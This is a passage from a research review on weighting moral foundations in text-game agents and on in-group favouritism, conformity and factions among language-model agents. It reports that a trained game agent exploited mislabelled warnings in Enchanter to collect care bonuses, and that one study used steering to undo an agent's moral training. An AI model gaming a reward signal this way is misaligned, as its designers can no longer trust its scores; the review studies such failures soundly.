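The trained agents described so far had rewards for care, fairness or cooperation, but not for loyalty, authority or sanctity. In *Patronus*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sagar (2026) built an agent with a separate weight for each of the five original foundations and had it play text adventure games. The agent, called MFT Patronus, did less harm than agents without these weights. The experiment provides little evidence about loyalty or authority, though, because those foundations hardly ever came up.

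### Adventure games with a good-or-bad label

In a text adventure, the program describes a scene in words and the player types commands such as "open door". *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 Infocom text adventures from the 1980s into a test of moral behaviour called Jiminy Cricket. The games award points for solving puzzles, mostly regardless of how the player solves them. In one scene the player earns points for killing a lizard gruesomely, and in another the player earns none for helping an old man. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

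A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every place where something morally relevant happens. Each label records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or someone else, and how severe it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder gets a 3 and theft a 2. "Bad" means bad if nothing outweighs it, so a theft that saves a life still counts as bad. The label doesn't record what kind of wrong an action is, so a designer can't use it to build an agent that avoids betrayal more strongly than theft.

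The agents use a small language model, trained on transcripts of human play, to suggest commands that fit the scene. A second network then estimates each command's value, the points it is likely to lead to. The agent picks a command at random, but each extra point of value multiplies a command's odds by e, about 2.7.

To make an agent moral, Hendrycks and colleagues lowered the value of bad commands just before the choice, a method called policy shaping:

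adjusted value = estimated value − 10 × (1 if the command is immoral, otherwise 0)

A penalty of 10 divides a command's odds by about 22,000, which amounts to a ban, so policy shaping in effect limits which actions an agent may take. It worked better than a penalty in the reward. When both agents had the hand-made labels, the one with policy shaping scored 0.13 for immorality, while the one that lost 0.5 points of reward for each immoral action scored 1.26. A penalty of 0.5 is small, though, and a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

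### From one label to ten

Sagar replaced the single label with ten, one virtue and one vice for each foundation. The vices are harm, cheating, betrayal, subversion and degradation. A language model, Qwen3-14B, labelled each game state that the students had marked, using a description of the state. For each foundation, it assigned 1 if the state showed the virtue, −1 if it showed the vice and 0 if neither applied. It was instructed to count attempted wrongs even when they failed, and to assign 0 when uncertain. It labelled each state three times, and Sagar kept the majority answer.

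Each agent's moral profile consists of five weights that add up to 1. The agent adjusts each command's value with this formula, in which a vice or virtue counts as 1 if the label is present and 0 if it isn't:

adjusted value = estimated value − 10 × the sum, over the five foundations, of weight × (vice − virtue)

Suppose the agent can steal a lamp, with an estimated value of 5, or bandage a stranger, with an estimated value of 1. The theft counts as cheating and the bandaging as care. If every weight is 0.2, the value of the theft falls from 5 to 3 and the value of the bandaging rises from 1 to 3, so the agent is equally likely to do either.

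The example also shows that the penalty is mild. Sagar kept the multiplier at 10 to match the earlier experiments, but because the weights add up to 1, an action loses the full 10 points only if it violates all five foundations. An ordinary theft loses about 2, which cuts the odds that the agent chooses it to roughly a seventh, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. A virtue in one foundation can also cancel a vice in another, so the agent may harm one character when doing so shows loyalty to another.

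### Political profiles as weights

Sagar took three of the four profiles from American questionnaire data that Graham and others published in 2011. The data give average scores for self-described liberals, moderates and conservatives, and Sagar divided each group's scores by that group's total so that the weights add up to 1. The fourth profile gives all five foundations equal weight.

| Weight on | Liberal | Moderate | Conservative | Equal |
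|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.262 | 0.237 | 0.195 | 0.200 |
| Fairness | 0.273 | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| Loyalty | 0.173 | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.200 |
| Authority | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.215 | 0.200 |
| Sanctity | 0.118 | 0.143 | 0.190 | 0.200 |

Using questionnaire scores as weights assumes that they measure how people trade one concern off against another, which they don't. Dividing by the total also removes the overall level of the scores. Someone who scores 5 on every foundation gets the same profile as someone who scores 1 on every foundation, though the first person presumably cares far more about morality.

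Each weight in the conservative profile is within 0.015 of its counterpart in the equal profile, so any large difference between those two agents is probably due to chance.

### Less vice, and virtue from a single game

Sagar trained the agents on five of the games, starting from five different points in each, for up to 10,000 steps. Of the two baseline agents, one had no moral term and the other used the earlier 10-point penalty, but with a classifier that judged each command from its wording alone. The table compares both baselines with the equal-weight agent.

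| Agent | Game completed | Vice per 1% completed | Vice per 1%, without *Enchanter* | Virtue per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal weights | 6.29% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| No moral term | 6.55% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Moral classifier | 5.00% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The agent with five weights committed about a third as much vice as the others and made nearly as much progress as the agent with no moral term. But none of the agents got far, and Sagar notes that the relation between morality and progress could change for agents that play well. The human walkthroughs, which finish the games, include some immoral actions, so a better player might face harder choices between morality and progress.

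The virtue figures are misleading because of *Enchanter*, one of the five games. In that game, when the player tries to walk into a dangerous area, such as quicksand, the game blocks the move and prints a warning. Qwen3-14B labelled these warnings as care, so an agent that tried to walk into quicksand got a bonus of about 2 points and, because the move failed, could try again.

*Enchanter* contained 19 of the 31 care labels in the five games. For the three political profiles, the average care score was 1.84 to 2.65 with *Enchanter* and at most 0.003 without it. Across all five games, the equal-weight agent's virtues outnumbered its vices, which Sagar took as a sign that the method encourages good actions as well as discouraging bad ones. Without *Enchanter*, virtue was close to zero for every agent, and only the reduction in vice remained.

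### Which differences followed the weights

If the weights work as intended, the liberal agent should cause the least harm and the conservative agent the least degradation, with the moderate agent in between on both. The table gives each agent's average total for the labels that came up often enough to compare.

| Label | Liberal | Moderate | Conservative | In the order of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
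| Harm | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Cheating | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | No |
| Degradation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes, before rounding |
| Sanctity | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes, before rounding |
| Care | 2.07 | 2.65 | 1.84 | No |
| Care, without *Enchanter* | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | Yes |

The moderate agent scored highest on care because it exploited the *Enchanter* warnings more than the others did, mostly in runs that began 20% of the way into the game. More troubling, the liberal and conservative agents cheated equally often, even though their weights differ most on fairness. Both agents' cheating totals jumped suddenly early in training, and Sagar suspects that they got stuck on a path that involved a lot of cheating. Totals for fairness, loyalty, betrayal, authority and subversion all rounded to zero.

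Even the results in the predicted order may be due to chance. The conservative and equal-weight agents have nearly identical weights, but the conservative agent completed 5.82% of the games with 0.04 of vice per 1% completed, while the equal-weight agent completed 6.29% with 0.03. The liberal agent completed 6.43% and the moderate agent 6.35%, both with 0.03 of vice. Two nearly identical profiles therefore differed almost as much as any two of the political ones. Three agents would also fall in the predicted order on harm one time in six by chance.

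The effect on harm is also smaller than the formula suggests. The penalty for a harmful command is 2.62 points for the liberal agent and 1.95 for the conservative agent. If both agents estimated the same values for their commands, the conservative agent's odds of choosing a harmful command over a neutral one would be almost twice the liberal agent's. In the games, the conservative agent did only 11% more harm. Much of the remaining harm may have come from scenes where the agents had few harmless commands to choose from, or where a harmful command could earn many points.

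### Errors in machine-made labels

The five games contained 767 labels, distributed very unevenly.

| Foundation | Virtue labels | Vice labels |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | 31 | 487 |
| Fairness / cheating | 10 | 109 |
| Loyalty / betrayal | 5 | 13 |
| Authority / subversion | 5 | 45 |
| Sanctity / degradation | 1 | 61 |

Harm made up 63.5% of the labels and loyalty 0.7%, partly because adventure games involve a lot of violence. Sagar also found that Qwen3-14B tended to default to care and harm. Similarly, the vision-language models that Yan and colleagues tested misclassified other violations as violations of care or fairness. Qwen3-14B was also given only the states that the students had already marked as good or bad, so it could not add disloyal acts they had not marked.

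Sagar, the only person to check the labels, reviewed a random sample of 150 and fully agreed with 106 (70.7%). Another 15 were partly right and 29 were entirely wrong. When guards injured the player, for instance, Qwen3-14B sometimes labeled this as respect for authority, although the player had not chosen to submit to anyone. It also labeled damage to a skeleton as harm in some places but not in others.

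The three rounds of labelling agreed closely, averaging between 0.85 and 0.995 depending on the label, where 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate. If a model makes the same mistake three times, the majority vote keeps it, as happened with the warnings in *Enchanter*.

Some of the noise comes from the games' original labels. For *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), trained crowd workers judged 81% of the labelled situations morally relevant when they saw them in context. The paper concludes that more detailed original labels are less reliable indicators of what people find acceptable in context. If the same holds for foundations, a set of ten labels will contain more errors than a single label.

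### The same labels steered and scored the agent

The labels that adjusted the agent's choices also determined its vice and virtue scores, which favours Patronus. If Qwen3-14B missed a cruel act, the agent received no penalty and the act didn't count towards its vice score. Walking towards quicksand likewise earned a bonus during play and a point for care afterwards. The students' good-or-bad labels would have provided a more independent score. Hendrycks and colleagues had intended those labels for evaluation only, so that agents would have to get their moral knowledge elsewhere.

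The classifier baseline had no access to labels and reached only 63.4% accuracy on a hard set of moral questions. The agent that Hendrycks and colleagues steered with the students' labels is a fairer comparison. The table shows their results for all 25 games.

| Agent | Immorality per 1% completed | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral term | 0.85 | 3.68% |
| Moral classifier | 0.52 | 3.64% |
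| Students' good-or-bad labels | 0.04 | 3.52% |

With a single label for each action, immorality fell to about a twentieth, while Patronus reduced vice to about a third. The two experiments used different games and measures, so they don't show that one label is better than ten. They do suggest that Patronus did well because of its labels rather than its five weights. Testing this would require an agent with one label and a 2-point penalty to play the same five games.

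Outside a game, an agent has no such labels. The labels describe what happens after a command, which may not be clear from the command's wording. In one of the games, "light candles with match" blows up the room and kills the player. Timmerman's 2023 bachelor's thesis at Delft, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, which shares its title with the original paper, tested a program that assigns foundations from the words alone. The program detected only 10 of the 465 morally relevant actions in the walkthroughs.

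The formula also scores each action by itself, so Patronus would penalise stealing a key even if the key freed a prisoner in the next room. *Ethics in Action* argues that a fixed score for each action ignores the moral value of what may follow, and proposes adding a constraint to the learning objective instead.

### One foundation at a time

Three years before Patronus, Timmerman ran a simpler experiment that gave all the moral weight to one foundation at a time. Five students labelled one of the games, a murder mystery called *Suspect*, by hand because the automatic program had failed. They scored each morally relevant action from −3 to 3 on each foundation and discussed recurring cases until they agreed. In the version shown here, the agent always took the command with the highest adjusted value. The immorality measure comes from the original labels and covers all kinds of wrongdoing.

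| Foundation with all the weight | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 1.62% |
| Care | 1.38 | 2.77% |
| Fairness | 0.80 | 0.52% |
| Loyalty | 5.52 | 2.41% |
| Authority | 0.66 | 0.19% |
| Sanctity | 4.32 | 5.18% |

The agents often got stuck in loops. The care agent kept dancing with another guest because the students had labelled dancing as care. The loyalty agent tried to enter a telephone and hit its head, sometimes repeating this 60 times, because the students had labelled the action as harm and this agent gave harm no weight. Timmerman ran each agent only once, so the numbers are unreliable, but the loops show how a positive moral score can reward repetition and how a weight of zero makes an agent ignore a whole class of wrongs.

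The fairness and authority agents had the lowest immorality for much the same reason. The students had labelled every theft as both cheating and subversion, so a weight on either foundation discouraged stealing. Separate weights for two foundations cannot produce different behaviour if their labels nearly always appear together.

Two other theses from the same project varied the overall weight on morality in *Suspect*. Lubbers (2023), in *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, found that agents that ignored game points got stuck almost immediately. Șerbănescu (2023), in *Balancing Multidimensional Morality and Progression*, gave the five foundations equal weights. One agent put morality first and used game points only to choose between morally neutral commands. It did nothing immoral and completed 1.81% of the game, against 1.34% for an agent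 that balanced morality and game points. Șerbănescu points out that the goal of *Suspect* is to solve a murder, so decent behaviour rarely puts the player at a disadvantage, and that the result may have been luck.

### Other agents steered by separate concerns

Patronus needs labels prepared in advance for every game. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, avoided this by training a separate classifier for each kind of wrong, including killing, stealing, unfairness and deception. They used MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions. They took an agent already trained to win points and blended its preferences with those of a classifier:

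probability of an action = (1 − α) × probability from the trained agent + α × probability from the classifier

When α is 0, the agent only pursues points, and when α is 1, it only avoids the chosen wrong. The classifiers that steer the agent learned from one set of games, and the agent was scored using human-made labels in ten other games, so the steering and the scoring were more independent than in Patronus. The table scales violations so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

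| Agent | Points | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with a moral penalty | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues' method leads to only slightly fewer violations than training with a moral penalty, and at α = 0.5 it loses almost half the points, though they present it as the better method. The violation totals for the steered agents are averages over agents that each avoided one kind of wrong. The method's strength is control over particular wrongs. When α was 1, steering an agent away from killing reduced killing from 162 to 50, and steering one away from deception reduced deception from 142 to 65.

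The wrongs were correlated, however. Agents that killed less also tended to steal less, but to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to killing in the games. A designer who raises one weight may therefore get more of another wrong. Mujtaba and colleagues also used the method in reverse, to undo much of the moral training of an agent that had learned with a penalty. The categories of wrong overlap with care and fairness, but none of them corresponds to loyalty, authority or sanctity.

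Researchers have steered language models by all five foundations, but have mostly measured what the models write. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in each model's internal activity for each foundation, then shifts the activity along it. In all 14 models tested, questionnaire answers changed roughly in proportion to the size of the shift. The models' political answers changed too, with the binding foundations linked to conservatism, as in studies of people. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) applies a similar method, along with prompts that describe a persona, to a Norwegian version of the questionnaire.

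Bai, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *IROTE*, argue that such questionnaires are too easy, since a model can imitate a trait in its answers and lose it in harder tasks. They used an automated search to find a short self-description that brings out a chosen trait. With this description, one small model's average score on a moral foundations questionnaire rose from 7.99 to 8.97. Its score on a test designed to elicit immoral sentence completions, where lower is better, fell from 72 to 36. This is stronger evidence than questionnaire answers alone, but the model was still only completing sentences.

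Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, trained five copies of a language model, one on examples of each foundation, and combined parts of their answers. The combined answers were more similar to human-revised reference answers than the best single model's answers were (0.910 against 0.866). But their method favours combinations of scores that differ most from one another, so a designer can't use it to make loyalty count twice as much as care. An earlier system that they compare with theirs combined answers according to a user's moral profile.

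An older experiment shows why designers should test what a model does. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that made GPT-3 score higher on one foundation than on the others in the questionnaire, then asked it to donate to Save the Children. It gave 39% less with the care prompt than with the loyalty prompt. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but a designer who had used the care prompt to make it more generous would have got a smaller donation than one who had used the loyalty prompt.

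## In-group loyalty in simulated societies and language-model agents

Loyalty rarely came up in the games Sagar's agent played, and the loyalty bonus of Avataneo and colleagues is a form of conditional reciprocity that does not depend on group membership. An agent with in-group preference has to know who belongs to its group as well as what they do. Some researchers have written group membership into an agent's objective or a simulated society. Others gave language-model agents arbitrary group labels without asking them to be loyal, and many of the agents still favoured their own group.

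### Weights on other agents' welfare

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, wanted to explain how children learn whose interests count and by how much. An agent in their model maximises

s × own welfare + (1 − s) × the sum, over everyone else, of weight × that person's welfare

where s is the weight on itself. At s = 1 the agent is selfish.

A designer couldn't list a weight for every person a robot might meet, so the model derives the weights from relationships. It uses five relationships besides the self: kin, in-group, direct reciprocity between two cooperating agents, indirect reciprocity among members of a wider cooperative community, and a relationship that holds between all people. Each relationship has its own weight, and these weights and s add up to 1. A person's weight is the sum of the weights for the relationships that apply, plus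 an optional term for personal affection.

Suppose a robot has weights of 0.4 for itself, 0.3 for its in-group, 0.2 for all people and 0.1 for direct reciprocity.

| Other agent | Relationships that apply | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate who returns favours | In-group, all people, direct reciprocity | 0.6 |
| Teammate | In-group, all people | 0.5 |
| Outsider who returns favours | All people, direct reciprocity | 0.3 |
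| Outsider | All people | 0.2 |

This robot gives 1 point to a teammate rather than 2 to an outsider, but it chooses the outsider if the outsider would get 3. It gives up a point of its own if that gains a teammate more than 1.33 points or an outsider more than 3.33.

No weight is negative, so an outsider's loss never raises the robot's score by itself. The robot would still take 2 points from an outsider to give 1 to a teammate, because the teammate's gain counts for 0.5 and the outsider's loss for only 0.4. In-group preference can therefore do harm without hostility when resources are scarce.

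The in-group can be any affiliation that a culture treats as morally relevant, such as gender, ethnicity, nationality or religion. The model can represent only one such affiliation at a time. A robot that should be loyal to a user, a team and a country would need three separate weights.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also show how a learner could infer other people's weights by watching their choices. The learner assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, which lets it generalise from a few observations. In a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups, the learner mostly saw its own relatives and group, so it quickly inferred their weights but remained much less certain about the other group's. A household robot that learned its values this way would have the same gap. The researchers suggest that a learner's concern can widen if it becomes attached to a single outsider,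 because it can resolve the resulting inconsistency by giving more weight to that outsider's whole group.

### Which loyalties survive

*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that differ in how far their concern extends, and measures their success by survival. It is the published version of *Why Are We Moral?*, whose finding about hidden moral types appears earlier in this report.

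GPT-5-mini controls the agents, which live in a text-based hunter-gatherer society. They lose health over time and regain it by collecting plants, which is safe, or by hunting animals, which pays more but goes better with partners. They can also talk, give health to others, rob, fight and have children. Children start life weak and inherit their parent's disposition. Each run begins with two agents of each kind:

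- Selfish agents care only about themselves.
- Kin-focused agents care for relatives and treat everyone else as a means.
- Reciprocal agents care for anyone who treats them the same way.
- Universal agents help everyone and harm nobody, even when others exploit them.

The table gives the number of runs in which each disposition still had living members after 80 steps. Several dispositions could survive in the same run.

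| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible dispositions | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden dispositions | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents and joined group hunts, then spent the surplus on their own children. Once a family was large enough, its members could live by cooperating with each other. When food was scarce, other agents could see which agents were less cooperative and avoided hunting with them. With less time to talk, kin-focused agents often failed to get the firm commitment they wanted before joining a hunt.

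Zhou and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that wider moral circles generally do better. Kin-focused agents led in the first setting, including when Qwen-3.5 or Kimi-K2.5 replaced GPT-5-mini. In each of the two harsh settings, reciprocal and universal agents differed by a single run. The effect of harsh conditions on kin-focused agents is clearer. They survived in six of the eight easy runs and none of the eight harsh ones, a difference that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. Kin-focused agents seem to do well only when the family can manage without outsiders.

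The poor record of selfish agents is less informative because, by definition, they have children but don't look after them, so their line is likely to die out whatever else they do. The simulation also has no teams or tribes. Reciprocal agents choose their in-group by how others behave, so their loyalty is closer to the formula of Avataneo and colleagues than to a sports fan's loyalty to a team.

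Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod studied groups with visible markers in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006). Their agents live on a grid. Each has one of four colours and two inherited rules, which determine whether it helps neighbours of its own colour and whether it helps neighbours of other colours. Helping slightly lowers the helper's chance of reproducing and raises the neighbour's chance by more. About three-quarters of the agents ended up helping only their own colour.

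The colours are arbitrary, but children appear next to their parents and inherit both colour and rules, so a neighbour of the same colour is probably a relative with the same rules. In-group preference spreads in this model because colour is a rough sign of kinship. If a manufacturer painted its robots at random, a robot's colour would give no information about its kinship or rules.

### Seeing outsiders as all alike

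In-group preference can also appear among purely self-interested agents that inherit no rules about groups. In *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, Montrey and Shultz (2019) randomly split 1,000 agents into two groups and gave each ten neighbours. Neighbours repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 3.

Each agent estimates two probabilities for every neighbour. One, p, is the chance that the neighbour cooperates when the agent cooperates. The other, q, is the chance that the neighbour cooperates when the agent defects. The agent calculates p from its own experience:

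p = (times both cooperated + 1) ÷ (times the agent cooperated + 2)

It calculates q the same way from the rounds in which it defected. It then cooperates if 3p − 1 > 3q, that is, if p exceeds q by more than 1/3.

At first both estimates are 1/2, so everyone defects. After five rounds of mutual defection with a neighbour, q has fallen to 1/7, the gap between the estimates is 0.36, and the agent tries cooperating. Cooperation across the population rose to about 84%, with no difference between insiders and outsiders.

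Montrey and Shultz then had agents keep a single pair of estimates for the entire other group, while still keeping separate estimates for each member of their own. An agent with five outsiders among its neighbours now meets its five defections in a single round, so cooperation with outsiders begins sooner than cooperation with insiders, but it soon collapses. When one outsider defects, the agent lowers its estimate for all of them and defects on neighbours who had not defected. Those neighbours then lower their estimate for the agent's whole group and defect in turn. Cooperation within each group continues because an agent punishes only the group member that defected.

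Raising the benefit of cooperation relative to its cost reduced the in-group preference. So did dividing the population into more groups, because fewer neighbours then shared a label. Giving agents fewer neighbours also reduced the preference when there were 20 groups, but it made little difference when there were two, even with only three neighbours per agent.

The model matters to designers because this kind of in-group preference has no term in the objective that they could delete. A delivery robot meets the condition if it keeps a reliability score for each robot in its own fleet but only one score for "the other company's robots". Scoring the other company's robots individually would remove the condition.

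### How language-model agents divide points

The psychologist Henri Tajfel found around 1970 that people favour members of their own group even when an experimenter has formed the groups arbitrarily. Researchers have since repeated this kind of experiment, called a minimal-group experiment, with language-model agents.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups. In each trial, one agent chose among 13 ways of dividing points between two others, where more for one always meant less for the other. When one recipient was from the agent's own group and the other was not, the agents shifted points towards the insider. This shift was statistically significant in all three versions of the task, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

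The shift disappeared when the agents read that the other group was entirely human. They then chose divisions near the middle, as they did between two members of the same group. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned norm of consideration for humans that restrains the in-group preference. The result fits that explanation but doesn't test it against others, because the experiment changed only the description of the other group.

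An agent in this task cannot keep any of the points it divides, and *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows that this restriction has a large effect. Chen placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold and had them divide points for ten rounds, with everyone's group visible. Each agent then made single decisions about how to split 10 points between an insider and an outsider. In one version the agent had to give all the points away, and in the other it could keep some. The experiment covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

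The table shows the points that went to the insider minus those that went to the outsider. The third column shows how much the ten rounds of shared history added to the label's effect.

| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving is costly | Added by history, giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
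| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

A group label alone therefore had a large effect on most models only when giving required no sacrifice. When it did, most of the in-group preference came from what the agents had seen. This preference also extended to strangers who carried the group's label but had never played.

To find out what the agents were learning from their history, Chen replaced the real ten rounds with invented ones.

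| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Every model favoured the other group after watching its own group do so, which is hard to explain by a fixed attachment to its own group. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe. GPT-6 Astra looked impartial in the live games because it opened with even splits and then saw only even splits. Claude Opus 5.5 is a partial exception, because it copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy preference for its own.

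How an individual had treated the agent could also matter more than the group label. When the insider had been stingy to the agent and the outsider generous, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the outsider. The four smallest still favoured the insider.

Few of Chen's agents accepted a free offer to move to a richer group. But in scenarios where they had moved, fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one. When two members of an agent's own group persecuted it for five rounds, most models stopped giving points even to members who had taken no part. An apology and the return of the stolen points each helped, but a public reprimand from the rest of the group usually helped most. This fits the conformity account, since a reprimand shows the agent what its group now approves of.

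The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, though the effect stayed sizeable in nine stronger models under every wording. Each condition also had only four to eight societies.

### Whose answers agents trust

In-group preference can apply to opinions as well as points. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants all giving the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models dropped their own answer for the wrong one in 13.3% of trials.

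| Groups | Own group gives the wrong answer | Other group gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Two model families | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The changes from 13.3% were statistically significant except for wrong answers from humans and from the model's own family. In a 1990 experiment on people that Soffer and colleagues cite, the equivalent figures were 32% without groups, 58% for the person's own group and 8% for the other group. The models therefore show a much smaller pull towards their own group than people do.

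The model's apparent improvement in rejecting a wrong answer from outsiders is a reaction to who gave the answer, and it would presumably discount a correct one too. The results for dissenters support this interpretation. A single ally who gives the right answer sharply reduces conformity among humans, but a correct ally from the majority's own group made no difference for the models. When the wrong majority was the model's own group and the correct ally was an outsider, conformity rose to 21.4%.

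Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut conformity without labels to 6.7% and shrank most of the group effects until they were no longer significant. Describing participants as safety-aligned changed how much the models trusted them but left the group effects in place. These findings apply mainly to models that answer immediately. Soffer and colleagues warn that such models may remain common because they are cheap.

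Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found a similar pattern using personal similarity instead of labels. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B the persona of an invented American, then showed them conflicting answers from one participant with a similar persona and one with a different persona. All three models accepted wrong answers more often from the similar participant, and the gap widened as the difference in similarity grew. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from the dissimilar participant. GPT-4o's bias was stronger in subjects where its baseline accuracy was lower (r = −0.70 across 57 subjects).

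Hiding the personas brought the bias close to zero. Lei and colleagues tried three prompts as remedies, and the simplest, an instruction to ignore identity and judge each argument on its logic, worked best. Their experiment is weaker evidence of loyalty than the one with coloured groups, because a model playing a person may be imitating that person's choice of whom to trust.

### Factions in a cooperative task

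In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) found that prompting agents with an identity reduced cooperation in groups of 9 to 25 agents. The agents came from up to five families of open-weight models (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM). The result weakens the case for in-group preference, which is easiest to defend when it helps a group work together.

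In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In another, they had to vote members out until only a few remained. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. The whole group succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained from the success of another agent in its family.

When agents could see one another's model family, they split into factions along family lines. The researchers measured how closely the clusters of agreement matched the families, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. In the leader game, the score was at most 0.08 without labels and between 0.24 and 0.53 with them. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the factions mostly followed the false labels rather than the real families. Arbitrary colours such as teal and coral also produced factions.

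Across the strictly cooperative tasks, the factions reduced success from 96% to 81%, and labelled groups used on average 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the units of text that a model produces). The table shows the results for labelled groups divided by those for unlabelled groups, for teams of 12. In the third task, the agents answered graduate-level science questions, and the elected leader's answer counted as the group's.

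| Task | Rounds | Tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing a leader | 1.46 | 1.82 | 0.86 |
| Voting members out | 1.09 | 1.35 | 0.61 |
| Science questions | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.89 |

Hiding the labels from the agents removed the factions. The program that coordinates the agents can still record which model is which. Del Giudice and colleagues tested only open-weight models in games of their own design, so the effect in ordinary software work could be larger or smaller.

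### The case for and against a partial machine

Societies disagree about when partiality is acceptable. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues observe that some treat giving a job to a relative as corruption, while others would think a man monstrous if he hired a stranger over his own brother.

One argument for machines that favor certain people appeals to special duties. A nurse owes the patients on her ward care that she doesn't owe to every sick person in the city. If a care robot left its patient whenever somebody down the street needed help slightly more, the patient couldn't rely on it. An owner who has paid for a robot, or a team that has planned its work around one, has a similar claim on it.

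The other main argument is that loyal groups cooperate better. Kin-focused agents did best in the hunter-gatherer society when food was plentiful. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, selfishness on behalf of one's group had an evolutionary advantage when preferences were hidden.

In *Towards more humane machines*, Paiva, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2018) describe a robot they built to play Sueca, a Portuguese card game for two teams of two. The robot treats its partner's moves as partly its own responsibility, so its model of emotion produces pride instead of admiration when the partner plays well, and shame instead of reproach when the partner plays badly. They expect such robots to be less self-centred and therefore more trustworthy, though whether they are trusted depends on how people react to them.

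Yet Paiva and colleagues also regard partiality as a defect of human empathy. People feel more distress for members of their own group and for victims who are physically present. They suggest that artificial empathy could keep the social benefits of human empathy without these limits. Some human partiality does come from limits that a machine needn't share, such as being unable to keep track of a thousand strangers individually. A robot can do this, and in Montrey and Shultz's model, keeping track of individuals is enough to prevent in-group preference.

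Impartial empathy is still a hope, though. Balkenius and colleagues propose that a robot learn right and wrong from cries and grimaces. Such a robot would learn most from the people it lives with, and could easily end up caring more about them than about people it never sees.

Cooperation looks like a weak argument for giving machines in-group loyalty. Robots that already share a goal don't need to prefer one another, and Del Giudice and colleagues found that labels made such groups less successful. When goals differ, reciprocal agents can cooperate based on how others behave, regardless of group membership.

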